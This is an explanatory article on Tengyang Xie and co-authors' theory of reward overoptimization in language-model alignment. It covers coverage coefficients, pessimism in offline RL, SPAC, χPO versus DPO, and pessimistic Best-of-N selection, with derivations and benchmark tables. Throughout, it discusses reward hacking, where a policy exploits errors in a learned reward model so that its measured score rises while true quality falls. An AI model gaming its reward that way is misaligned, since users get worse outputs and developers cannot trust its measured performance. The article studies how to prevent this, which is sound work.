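# Tengyang Xie on reward overoptimization, coverage and pessimism in alignment

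## What do coverage and pessimism mean, and where did Xie's argument begin?

Tengyang Xie is an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the UW–Madison Data Science Institute's *Tengyang Xie* page. Xie works mainly on the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to act from rewards. Every paper in dblp's *Tengyang Xie* bibliography, which runs to May 2025, has co-authors, so any position attributed to Xie is shared with collaborators, who vary from paper to paper.

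The papers concern a failure that appears when a developer trains a language model to score well on a learned measure of quality. Such a measure is trustworthy only for responses like those in the data behind it, and training pushes the model towards other responses. When the data are fixed, Xie and the co-authors recommend pessimism, which means valuing each candidate model at the low end of what the data allow. (When developers can collect new data during training, some of the same people recommend optimism instead.)

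### Learning from comparisons

The usual training procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a model that already follows instructions tolerably well. This is the reference policy. A policy, in this literature, is any rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt. The reference policy writes two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, a paper that Xie co-wrote, assume as most of the field does that these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a true reward r, and the probability that response a beats response b is

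exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The better response wins about 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and about 95% when it is 3. Nobody observes r directly, so developers fit a reward model, r̂, by choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They then adjust the policy to maximize its average score under r̂, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is a constant times the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's, averaged over the policy's own responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

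Reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the score under r̂ keeps rising while true quality falls. Huang and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because a fixed set of comparisons contains no evidence about responses that the reference policy almost never produces, so the learner cannot check what it would gain by producing them. Huang and colleagues also raise the central question in this line of work: do the comparisons contain too little information for any algorithm to help, or do the usual algorithms waste the information that is there? Xie and co-authors take the second view, for reasons that come from theory older than its application to language models.

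### What the coverage coefficient measures

Coverage is a matter of how often the reference policy would have produced what the new policy produces. Huang and colleagues measure it with the coefficient

C(π) = the average, over responses drawn from π, of π(response) / π_ref(response).

If π is the reference policy itself, C equals 1, its lowest possible value. If π always gives the same response, which the reference policy gives with probability 1/1,000, C equals 1,000.

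The coefficient matters because it converts an error on the reference policy's responses into a possible error on another policy's. Suppose the reward model has root-mean-square error ε on reference responses, so that the average of (r̂ − r)² over them is ε². To get the average error on π's responses, one can reweight the reference responses by the ratio π/π_ref and then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two root-mean-squares:

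average over π of |r̂ − r|
= average over π_ref of (π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r|
≤ √(average over π_ref of (π/π_ref)²) · ε
= √C(π) · ε.

The last line holds because one of the two factors of π/π_ref turns the average over reference responses back into an average over π's, which leaves exactly C(π). (Comparisons reveal only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so the formal theorems bound errors in differences, but the step is the same.)

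If ε = 0.01 and C = 1,000, the bound is about 0.32, nearly a third of the scale when rewards run from 0 to 1. The error can actually be this large. A reward model could be perfect except on a set of responses that the reference policy writes once in a thousand times, and overrate those by 0.32. Its root-mean-square error on reference responses would still be 0.01, and it would look excellent on a validation set drawn from the reference policy. But a policy that writes only the overrated responses would get the full 0.32 of undeserved reward.

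An optimizer tends to find such a policy because it selects for high estimated reward, which overrated responses have. If G is some good policy, the regret, meaning G's true average reward minus the chosen policy's, can be as large as √C(G)·ε + √C(chosen)·ε. Nobody knows before training which policy the optimizer will choose, so a guarantee has to assume good coverage of every policy it could choose. This assumption is called all-policy concentrability, and it is unrealistic for a language model, which can write almost anything.

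Suppose the optimizer instead maximizes the estimated reward minus √C(π)·ε, which is a lower bound on each policy's true reward. The chosen policy has the highest lower bound, so its true reward is at least G's lower bound, which is at most 2√C(G)·ε below G's true reward. This bound on the regret doesn't depend on the chosen policy's coverage. If C(G) is 4, the regret is at most 0.04 even when many candidate policies have C = 1,000, whereas the bound for the greedy optimizer is 0.34. A guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match is known as single-policy concentrability, and Huang and colleagues call it the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning. Since the reference policy has C = 1, such a guarantee also means that training never makes the model much worse than it was. But it offers little if the data cover all the really good policies badly.

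The weak point of this sketch is the penalty, which requires knowing ε and computing C for each candidate. Most of the technical work in the field is finding a lower bound that is valid, not too low, and computable.

### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Xie's first prominent answer came in 2021, from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, and concerned sequential decisions. In offline reinforcement learning the learner has a fixed log, say of a robot's movements or a hospital's treatments. Each record holds a state s, an action a, the reward that followed and the next state s′. The learner cannot try anything new. For a policy π, the value function Q(s,a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

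Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, π)),

where R(s,a) is the immediate reward and Q(s′, π) is the value of the next state when π picks the action there. Value now is reward now plus discounted value later. The Bellman error of any other function f is the gap between the two sides when f takes the place of Q.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that starts with a class of candidate value functions, such as all those a given neural network can express. For each policy, the algorithm measures how badly each candidate violates the Bellman equation on the logged data. Random transitions inflate this measurement even for the true value function, so the algorithm subtracts the smallest loss that any candidate achieves in predicting the same targets. It keeps every function whose remaining error is below a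 set tolerance. The policy's score is the lowest value that any of these functions predicts for it at the starting state. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest score.

If the tolerance is wide enough for the true value function to survive, the score cannot exceed the policy's true value, and the argument of the previous section goes through. Xie and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret against a covered policy is at most of the order of

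√C · V_max / (1 − γ) · √(log(number of value functions × number of policies) / n),

where n is the number of records and V_max is the largest possible value. Four times the data halves the error, and four times the coverage coefficient doubles it. Here C is the largest ratio, over the candidate value functions, between the squared Bellman error on the states and actions that the comparison policy visits and the squared Bellman error on the data. It is never larger than the worst-case ratio of probabilities and can be much smaller, since two sets of situations may look quite different and still be alike in everything the value functions can register. The definition has had a life of its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, none of whom worked on the 2021 paper, adopt it for choosing which pairs of logged robot trajectories to show to human judges.

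The bound rests on two assumptions about the class of value functions. Realizability means that, for every policy under consideration, the class contains a function close to the true value function. Completeness means that computing the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from any function in the class gives a result close to some function in the class. Completeness is the more awkward assumption because enlarging the class can break it. When either assumption holds only approximately, an error term remains that more data will not remove. The theorem does not require the data to cover everything, but for policies that go beyond the data, the bound has an extra term that grows with how much the surviving functions disagree there.

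Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) had already shown why pessimism is needed, using a small example in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Suppose the log covers several actions with equal true reward, most of them tried thousands of times and one tried once. The average for the rarely tried action is so noisy that it will often come out highest, and a greedy learner then picks that action because the data on it are poor. To prevent this, they subtract a penalty from the estimated value of every state and action, at least as large as the possible estimation error there. Regret is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path. They work out a concrete version for rewards and transitions that are linear in known features, and prove that no method can do better in that setting except by factors of the number of features and the length of the task.

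Xie and colleagues object to applying a penalty at every point. Each penalty has to be valid separately, which can make the method far more pessimistic than the data warrant. Suppose a policy chooses among 100 actions with equal probability, and the data permit any value function whose total squared deviation from the best fit is at most 0.25. The best-fit value of any single action could then be 0.5 too high, so a pointwise method subtracts 0.5 from every action's value, and therefore from the policy's score. But no permitted function is 0.5 lower everywhere, and the lowest average that one can give is only 0.05 below the best fit. Xie and colleagues avoid the excess penalty by scoring the policy with one consistent function at a time. In the linear setting with few actions, their method needs less data than that of Jin and colleagues by a factor of about the number of features.

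The 2021 algorithm requires more computation than the linear method of Jin and colleagues, which needs only a regression at each step of the task. It has to evaluate every policy pessimistically before choosing one, which is infeasible for any large class. Xie and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm that improves one policy gradually and replaces the strict tolerance with a weighted penalty on Bellman error. Its general error bound shrinks only as n to the power −1/5, so halving the bound takes 32 times the data instead of four times. The paper contains no experiments with either algorithm.

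### Pessimism relative to the policy behind the data

A practical method followed a year later. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed what the lower bound is a bound on. Instead of a policy's value, they bound its advantage over the behavior policy, the one that produced the log (the counterpart of the reference policy in RLHF). They set this up as a game between an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which is a value function f. For each policy the critic is the function that minimizes

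(average over the data of f(s, π) − f(s, a)) + β · (squared Bellman error of f),

where a is the action in the log and f(s, π) the value of what π would do in the same state. The actor is the policy that maximizes the first term, given that critic. The weight β sets how strongly the critic must agree with the data, so a small β means more pessimism.

With unlimited data, the relative form of pessimism guarantees a policy at least as good as the behavior policy for any β of zero or more. If f is the policy's true value function, the Bellman error is zero and the first term is proportional to the policy's true advantage over the behavior policy. Because the critic chooses f to minimize the sum, its first term can't be higher than this. The behavior policy's first term is zero for every f, so the actor can always reach zero by copying it, and any policy that scores zero or more is at least as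 good as the behavior policy. Setting β to zero therefore yields imitation of the logged behavior, whereas under the earlier, absolute form of pessimism it disconnects the critic from the data and makes the result meaningless. With finite data, Cheng and colleagues prove the same guarantee up to a sampling error, provided β grows more slowly than the number of records. Competing with the best covered policy still requires a well-chosen β.

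The proof requires the policy class to include the behavior policy, a condition that may have failed in some of the experiments. On simulated walking and hopping robots from the D4RL benchmark, the method did very well. On one hopping dataset with a behavior score of 14.9, it scored 102.5, while CQL, a well-known pessimistic method, scored 48.6. But on datasets that include human demonstrations of hand manipulation, it scored far below the demonstrators (53.1 against 207.8 on a pen-turning task), as did every other offline method in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class could not represent the people's behavior. They also selected β for each dataset by trying policies out in the simulator, which a strictly offline learner cannot do, although a performance floor that holds for all β makes such trials safer.

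### The same game with a language model

With collaborators at Princeton, Xie returned to this game in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, or SPAC (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024). SPAC treats a prompt as the state and a complete response as a single action. There is no next state, so the Bradley–Terry loss on the human comparisons replaces the Bellman error. In each round, the critic is the reward function that minimizes the sum of the current policy's average advantage over responses from the data and λ times that loss. This is the reward function least favorable to the policy that still fits people's choices reasonably well. SPAC then updates the policy by multiplying each response's probability by exp(f/η), where f is the critic and η sets the step size, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

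Only the critic's average over the policy's own responses has to be a lower bound. This makes the scheme workable at scale, since nobody knows how to build a valid error bar for each separate response of a neural network. Ji and colleagues then use the same trick as DPO. The update rule implies that f equals η times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, plus a constant for each prompt. The constants cancel because every term compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this into the critic's objective leaves a single loss for the new policy, with no reward model to store. The method becomes DPO with one round and a very large λ. If λ is zero, it becomes SPIN, an earlier self-play method that trains a model to imitate demonstrations.

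Under single-policy concentrability, their theorem bounds the regret against the optimal policy by terms that shrink as 1/√n in the number of comparisons and 1/√T in the number of rounds. The bound also depends on two constants that may be large. The first, κ, multiplies the main term and grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, because comparisons give little information about how much better a response is when it nearly always wins. For rewards between −5 and 5, κ is about 150. The second is the coverage coefficient for the optimal policy. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best response, while the reference policy may give any particular long response a probability of one in many billions. Ji and colleagues define coverage through the class of reward functions, which can make the coefficient far smaller than the ratio of these probabilities,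 but they do not estimate it for a real model.

They started from a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and used about 60,000 comparisons that GPT-4 had judged. SPAC ran for three rounds, each on a third of the prompts. The scores are from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Two of them are TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8k, which tests grade-school mathematics.

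| Model | Average of six tests | TruthfulQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 | 43.03 | 39.65 |
| DPO | 61.95 | 49.52 | 36.01 |
| SPIN, best round | 62.68 | 57.66 | 38.97 |
| SPAC, third round | 64.47 | 55.78 | 40.86 |

SPAC did better than the two methods it reduces to at the extremes of λ, which is some evidence for the mixture. Nearly half of its gain over the starting model comes from TruthfulQA. In mathematics, which the training comparisons did not cover, DPO's score fell and SPAC's did not. Ji and colleagues conjecture that pessimism limited the forgetting. All of these results come from one random seed. More importantly, Ji and colleagues did not track a learned reward against a true one during training, so the experiment tests whether SPAC makes a good model but barely tests whether it prevents overoptimization.

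The algorithm Ji and colleagues ran also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem needs a λ that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. Values that large made training numerically unstable, so they passed the critic's term through a smoothing function and used a λ as small as 1.0. The theorem also covers a policy drawn at random from all rounds, while the table shows the policy from one round. Huang and colleagues, again including Xie, later cited Ji and colleagues' work among algorithms that are "not feasible to implement in a way that is faithful to theory". They offered χPO, a small change to DPO's formula, as an algorithm that can be implemented faithfully.

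## Why does χPO replace the usual KL penalty?

Huang and colleagues trace overoptimization to the KL penalty, which they consider too weak. Developers add the penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. But KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error in the reward depends on the ratio itself. Suppose a policy gives 10% of its probability to a response that the reference policy writes once in a million times, and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence is only about 1.1, but its coverage coefficient is about 10,000, so by the √C·ε bound its reward error could be 100 times the error on reference responses.

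The argument covers only statistical causes of declining quality. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality can also fall because of how the optimizer behaves on the training objective, and a better penalty may not help with that.

### From DPO to χPO

DPO starts from a fact about the KL-penalized objective. If β is the weight on the penalty, the policy that maximizes average reward minus β times KL is

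π(response) = π_ref(response) · exp(r(response)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log z + β log Z, where z is the ratio π/π_ref. Z cancels in each comparison, as the constants did in SPAC, so under the Bradley–Terry model the preferred response wins with probability

σ(β log z₊ − β log z₋),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and z₊ and z₋ are the ratios for the preferred and the rejected response. DPO picks the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable under this formula, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

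χPO repeats the derivation with a different penalty, the sum of the KL divergence and the χ² divergence. The χ² divergence is the coverage coefficient C(π), up to constants. The optimal policy now satisfies r = β(z + log z) plus a constant, so the only real change to the DPO formula is to write z + log z in place of log z. (χPO also clips the difference between the two terms to at most twice the reward range in either direction.)

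χPO still needs the KL term because, under a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give poor responses a probability of exactly zero. If several responses have z = 0, the differences between their rewards can't be recovered from their ratios. Even a small KL term keeps every probability positive, because log z falls without limit as z approaches zero. Huang and colleagues prove essentially the same guarantee for any KL weight greater than 0 and at most 1.

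The added z matters most for responses that the policy favors. Let R be the range of the rewards. The probabilities under both policies sum to 1, so some response has a ratio z of at most 1, which makes its z + log z at most 1. Every other response's reward is at most R higher, so its z + log z is at most 1 + R/β, which also limits z to 1 + R/β. The same reasoning for KL limits log z to R/β, so z can grow to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the caps on z are 11 for χPO and about 22,000 for DPO.

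### Bias and overoptimization

Let ε be the error, on reference responses, of the reward model that the trained policy implies. Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy maximizes this implied reward minus the mixed penalty. Its regret against a policy G therefore has two sources. The penalized score may undervalue G, by up to √C(G)·ε + β·C(G). It may also overvalue the trained policy, by up to

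√C(trained)·ε − β·C(trained).

However large C(trained) is, this expression never exceeds ε²/(4β), because the penalty eventually outgrows the error. So, up to constants,

regret ≤ √C(G)·ε + β·C(G) + ε²/β.

The trained policy's coverage cancels, so this is a single-policy guarantee. A KL penalty can't cancel it, because a logarithm grows more slowly than a square root. The second term is bias, since a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to match G. The third is overoptimization, which a small β makes worse.

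The best β is about ε/√C(G), which reduces the bound to about √C(G)·ε. But nobody knows C(G) for the policy they hope to match, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose this β from data. Setting β to about ε doesn't require knowing C(G), but it gives a bound of about C(G)·ε, which is ten times larger when C(G) is 100.

The reward range is a bigger practical worry. The bound on ε contains a factor of e^(2R), which is about 7 when R = 1 and 22,000 when R = 5, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this factor. The factor has the same cause as the constant κ in SPAC, and Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. So for realistic reward ranges, the theorem is better evidence about how error scales with coverage than about how much data a developer needs.

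χPO also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) relax this assumption by replacing the logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice. The logarithmic loss on one mislabeled comparison can be arbitrarily large, but the squared loss is at most 1. Their contribution is theoretical, with proofs of single-policy guarantees that hold even when some fraction of the labels is arbitrary.

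### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single prompt and four possible responses. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5. Two others are rare under the reference policy, one with a true reward of 1 and the other with 0. The learner chooses between two reward functions that differ only in which rare response gets the 1. With n = 10 comparisons, the data contain neither rare response about 12% of the time. Both reward functions then fit the data equally well, so the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows the result for β = 0.1.

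| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3% | 72.3% |
| Rare, good | 5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Rare, bad | 5% | 0 | 1 | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Common, bad | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% |

DPO multiplies each reference probability by exp(fitted reward/0.1). This gives 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74.2 for the safe response, 0.05 × e¹⁰ ≈ 1,101.3 for the rare bad one, and a combined 0.45 for the other two. Dividing by the total of about 1,176 gives the percentages. χPO solves z + log z = (fitted reward/0.1) − c for each response, with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Here c ≈ 3.18, and z is about 1.45 for the safe response, 5.17 for the rare bad one and 0.04 for each of the others. The true average reward is then about 0.03 under DPO and 0.36 under χPO, so the regret compared with always giving the safe response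 is 0.47 for DPO and 0.14 for χPO.

DPO has cut the probability of the safe response from 50% to 6%, even though the data cover that response well and its fitted reward is correct. Several research groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses during training, and this example offers one explanation.

Still, β = 0.1 is a poor choice for DPO. At β = 0.55 its regret falls to about 0.16, compared with about 0.13 for χPO at its best. To show that tuning β doesn't fix DPO in general, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt, on which both candidate reward functions are correct but the safe response is better by only a small margin. A small β fails on the original prompt, and a large β keeps the policy too close to the reference policy to exploit the margin on the new one. In this construction DPO's regret shrinks no faster than 1/log n, whereas χPO's shrinks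 as 1/√n. At these rates, halving the regret requires squaring the number of comparisons for DPO but only quadrupling it for χPO.

### The summarization test

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of online posts. They trained Pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter model, and had GPT-4o compare the model's summaries with those in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

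| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally in the standard setup, which uses a penalty strength of β = 0.05 and one epoch of training, but χPO is less sensitive to bad settings. With a tenth of the usual penalty, DPO's performance collapses and χPO's doesn't, as the theory predicts. Even so, χPO also lost more than eight points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05.

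The experiment used a modified version of the algorithm in the theorem. The ratio z can be large enough to make training unstable, so Huang and colleagues searched over variants that raise z to a power and reweight the logarithm. In every setting but one, they used the fourth root of z. This penalty lies between KL and χ², and they expect it to have a similar guarantee with a slower rate. If R = 1 and β = 0.05, it raises the limit on the ratio from 21 to as much as 194,000, compared with 485 million for KL. χPO had some advantage in the comparison because DPO had no extra parameters to search over.

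### Is χPO pessimism or just a stronger penalty?

χPO is itself a regularizer, so one may ask what separates it from the many heuristic penalties that people have tried. The difference is that its penalty tracks the possible error in the reward. But C(π) measures how well the reference policy covers π, and the learner needs to know how well the data do. The two agree only if the reference policy wrote the responses that people compared. Developers often use comparisons between other models' responses instead, and then χPO penalizes distance from the wrong distribution.

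Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that this can reduce reward. In their example there are three responses, and the data cover the best one well but contain only one comparison involving a poor one, which the poor response wins by luck. If the initial model finds all three about equally likely, C(π) can't exceed about 3, so the penalty for moving to the poor response is small. DPO, and χPO with β up to 1/3, then have at least about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of reward on a scale from 0 to 1. They note that this doesn't contradict the theorem of Huang and colleagues, because the example violates the theorem's assumption about the data.

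Their experiments with Llama-3-8B fit this account fairly well. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. SimPO is a heuristic variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and divides log-probabilities by response length.

| Prompts and source of responses | DPO | DPO + supervised loss | χPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses | 18.52 | 18.33 | 11.06 | 25.35 |
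| UltraFeedback, existing responses | 22.53 | 19.11 | 13.16 | 24.38 |
| HelpSteer2, model's own responses | 40.87 | 39.85 | 42.10 | 43.23 |
| UltraFeedback, model's own responses | 44.20 | 45.98 | 44.25 | 43.24 |

χPO did much worse than DPO on existing responses and about equally well on the model's own. The comparison is not clean, because the last two rows also start from a stronger model, and they use only the best and worst of five or ten samples where the theorem assumes two random ones. Even so, a developer with someone else's data would have done better with a heuristic that has no guarantee at all.

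*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tries to get pessimism directly from the data. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a DPO-like policy on each. It then weights each response by the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment for scale. Policies trained on different data tend to disagree where data are scarce, so the minimum acts as a lower bound, and PEPO doesn't require knowing which models wrote the responses or how good the coverage is. On UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models including GPT-4, PEPO beat the initial Llama-3-8B model 76.1% of the time, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with a supervised loss. With Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These results are from each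 method's best epoch, so they don't measure how well the methods withstand overtraining. PEPO's theorem also covers only finite tables of prompts and responses, and its bound on the data needed grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is astronomically large for a language model.

Support for χ² over KL also comes from work outside preference data. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) study both hand-written and learned proxy rewards. They assume only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable χ² penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. They trained policies online in simulations of traffic control, pandemic response and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. χ² regularization often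 reached a higher true reward than KL and was less sensitive to the penalty weight.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A rival proposal keeps DPO's formula and adds a supervised loss, which raises the probability of responses in the data, usually the preferred ones. Liu and colleagues (2024), among others, derive it from a game like SPAC's between a policy and the least favorable reward function, with a KL penalty added. They prove a single-policy guarantee for this game with general reward functions. To turn the game into a simple loss, they reverse the order so that the reward function is chosen first and the policy is chosen in response. This change is harmless if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning the class contains the average of any two of its functions. Linear functions have this property, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't.

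Huang and colleagues use their two-prompt example to show that the loss can fail without convexity. When the data contain neither rare response, both reward functions fit equally well, and the policies they imply have the same supervised loss. No weight on the extra term separates them, so the regret is as bad as DPO's. Huang and colleagues find this surprising because Xie and other co-authors had shown in 2024 that *subtracting* the supervised term in online training gives an optimistic method that needs no convexity. But a class of two functions is an extreme case. A large network can come much closer to averaging two reward functions, and nobody has shown how often the failure occurs in real training.

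The experiments don't settle the question either. DPO with a supervised loss did better than χPO on existing responses in Rashidinejad and Tian's tests, but worse in Barla and colleagues' tests. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that adding the loss to DPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the uncorrected rate at 21.9%. Rashidinejad and Tian do find that a length-adjusted version of the term, used inside their own method, avoids the failure in their three-response example.

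### When a KL penalty is enough

The case against KL depends partly on how one measures success. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, judge a policy by its reward minus the penalty, which makes sense if staying near the reference policy is valuable in itself. By this standard, KL regularization needs only single-policy coverage, and doubling the data halves the error. But their algorithm also subtracts an explicit uncertainty term from the estimated reward, so the result doesn't come from KL alone. They also prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable with KL. For penalties whose defining function is strongly convex, as that of χ² is, they need neither the uncertainty term nor any coverage condition. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under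 Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that, without pessimism, KL results with the same fast rate either require coverage of all policies or include a factor that can grow exponentially in 1/β, similar to the exp(R/β) cap on DPO's ratios. Pessimistic reward estimates reduce this dependence to a polynomial.

Whether a KL penalty works also depends on the kind of error in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are not rare enough, a policy can get a very high estimated reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward. The policy does this by moving a little probability to hugely overrated responses. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty can work. A χ² penalty needs a weaker assumption, since the √C·ε argument requires only a finite mean squared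 error on reference responses. Huang and colleagues assume bounded rewards, which rules out heavy tails, so their objection to KL applies even when errors are not heavy-tailed.

### Preferences that no reward can describe

These guarantees for χPO assume that each response has a reward. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which Huang and colleagues call a minimax winner. They prove that an algorithm can fail to find such a policy even if the reference policy covers it well. Their proof uses two situations that differ only in people's preferences, with a minimax winner well covered in both. For any algorithm and any amount of data, in one of the two situations some other policy will on average beat the algorithm's policy at least 53% of the time.

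This is because how good a policy is depends on all its possible opponents, and the data may not cover some of them. In this setting overoptimization is a problem of missing information, so the claim that algorithms waste the information they have holds only when a reward underlies people's choices. Huang and colleagues still give an iterative version of χPO, in which the policy plays against itself, that works under a stronger coverage condition. For every policy, the data must cover some response strategy that does nearly as well against it as the best one.

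## Does pessimism help when a model chooses among sampled answers?

Developers can use a reward model without training the policy. In Best-of-N, they sample N answers to a prompt from the reference policy and return the one the reward model scores highest. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how this method overoptimizes and adapts the χ² penalty from χPO to prevent it. Xie is not an author, but the paper extends the χPO paper, which he wrote with Audrey Huang, two of her coauthors here (Akshay Krishnamurthy and Dylan Foster) and others.

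### What any selection rule can achieve

Huang, Block and colleagues fix a single prompt and take the reward model as given, with root-mean-square error ε on the reference policy's answers. An algorithm can sample answers and use each one's reward-model score and its probability under the reference policy. They measure the algorithm's efficiency by the number of answers it samples. The reward model's training data affect the analysis only through ε.

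They first prove a lower bound on regret for every algorithm of this kind. For any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest possible, there is a case in which the regret against some policy with coverage coefficient at most C is at least ¼·√C·ε. If C = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.025. Extra samples don't help, because they provide more scores from the reward model but no true rewards. Good coverage is therefore necessary, and no algorithm of this kind can improve on the √C·ε that pessimism achieved in training by more than a constant factor.

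### Why N can't do two jobs

For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the regret of Best-of-N against a policy G is at most

C(G)/N + √N·ε.

The first term is the error from drawing too few samples. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under G as under the reference policy may take about 1,000 samples to appear. Answers for which this ratio exceeds N make up at most C(G)/N of G's answers, so N samples will miss roughly that share.

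The second term is overoptimization. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient C of Best-of-N is therefore at most N, so the √C·ε bound on the reward error becomes √N·ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 at N = 100 and 1, the entire reward range, at N = 10,000.

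If C(G) = 4, the sum is smallest at N ≈ 86, where it is about 0.14, compared with a target of √C·ε = 0.02. The relative gap widens as reward models improve, because the tuned bound shrinks as ε^(2/3). Cutting the reward model's error to an eighth reduces the bound fourfold but the target eightfold. A better analysis wouldn't remove the gap, because for every N, Huang, Block and colleagues construct a case with good coverage in which the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), so no rule that sets N from C and ε alone can do better.

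In best-of-N, N is both the search budget and the only regularizer. Finding rare good answers takes a large N, but a large N also lets the method pick rare answers that the reward model overrates. Best-of-N does come close to the optimal rate when G's *largest* probability ratio is small, not just its average ratio, and this exception matters in the experiments.

### How InferenceTimePessimism selects an answer

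The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to two parameters. N sets the search budget, and β sets the weight on a χ² penalty. The policy that maximizes the average score minus this penalty has a simple form, which the algorithm imitates:

1. Sample N answers from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0)/β over the samples equals 1.
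3. Give each answer the weight max(score − λ, 0)/β. This is the ratio of its new probability to its old one.
4. Go through sampled answers in turn, accepting each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers score 0.5, one in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0. With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.30. The weights are about 2 for an answer that scores 0.5, 7 for one that scores 1, and zero for the rest. The algorithm accepts every top-scoring answer it draws and 28% of those that score 0.5, so it stops after about seven samples on average. It returns a top-scoring answer only 0.7% of the time, however large N is. Best-of-N returns one 63% of the time at N = 1,000 and almost always at N = 8,192.

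If the top-scoring answers are worthless and the other scores are correct, the average true reward is 0.50 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.18 for Best-of-N at N = 1,000. But Best-of-N with N = 10 would get 0.49, so a good choice of N does nearly as well in this case. If the top-scoring answers are in fact worth 1, pessimism misses almost all of the possible gain.

The χ² penalty also saves computation. Its weights can't exceed about 1/β, so on the order of 1/β samples, times a logarithmic factor, are enough. Under a KL penalty, the cap is exponential in 1/β, so the same procedure could need far more samples.

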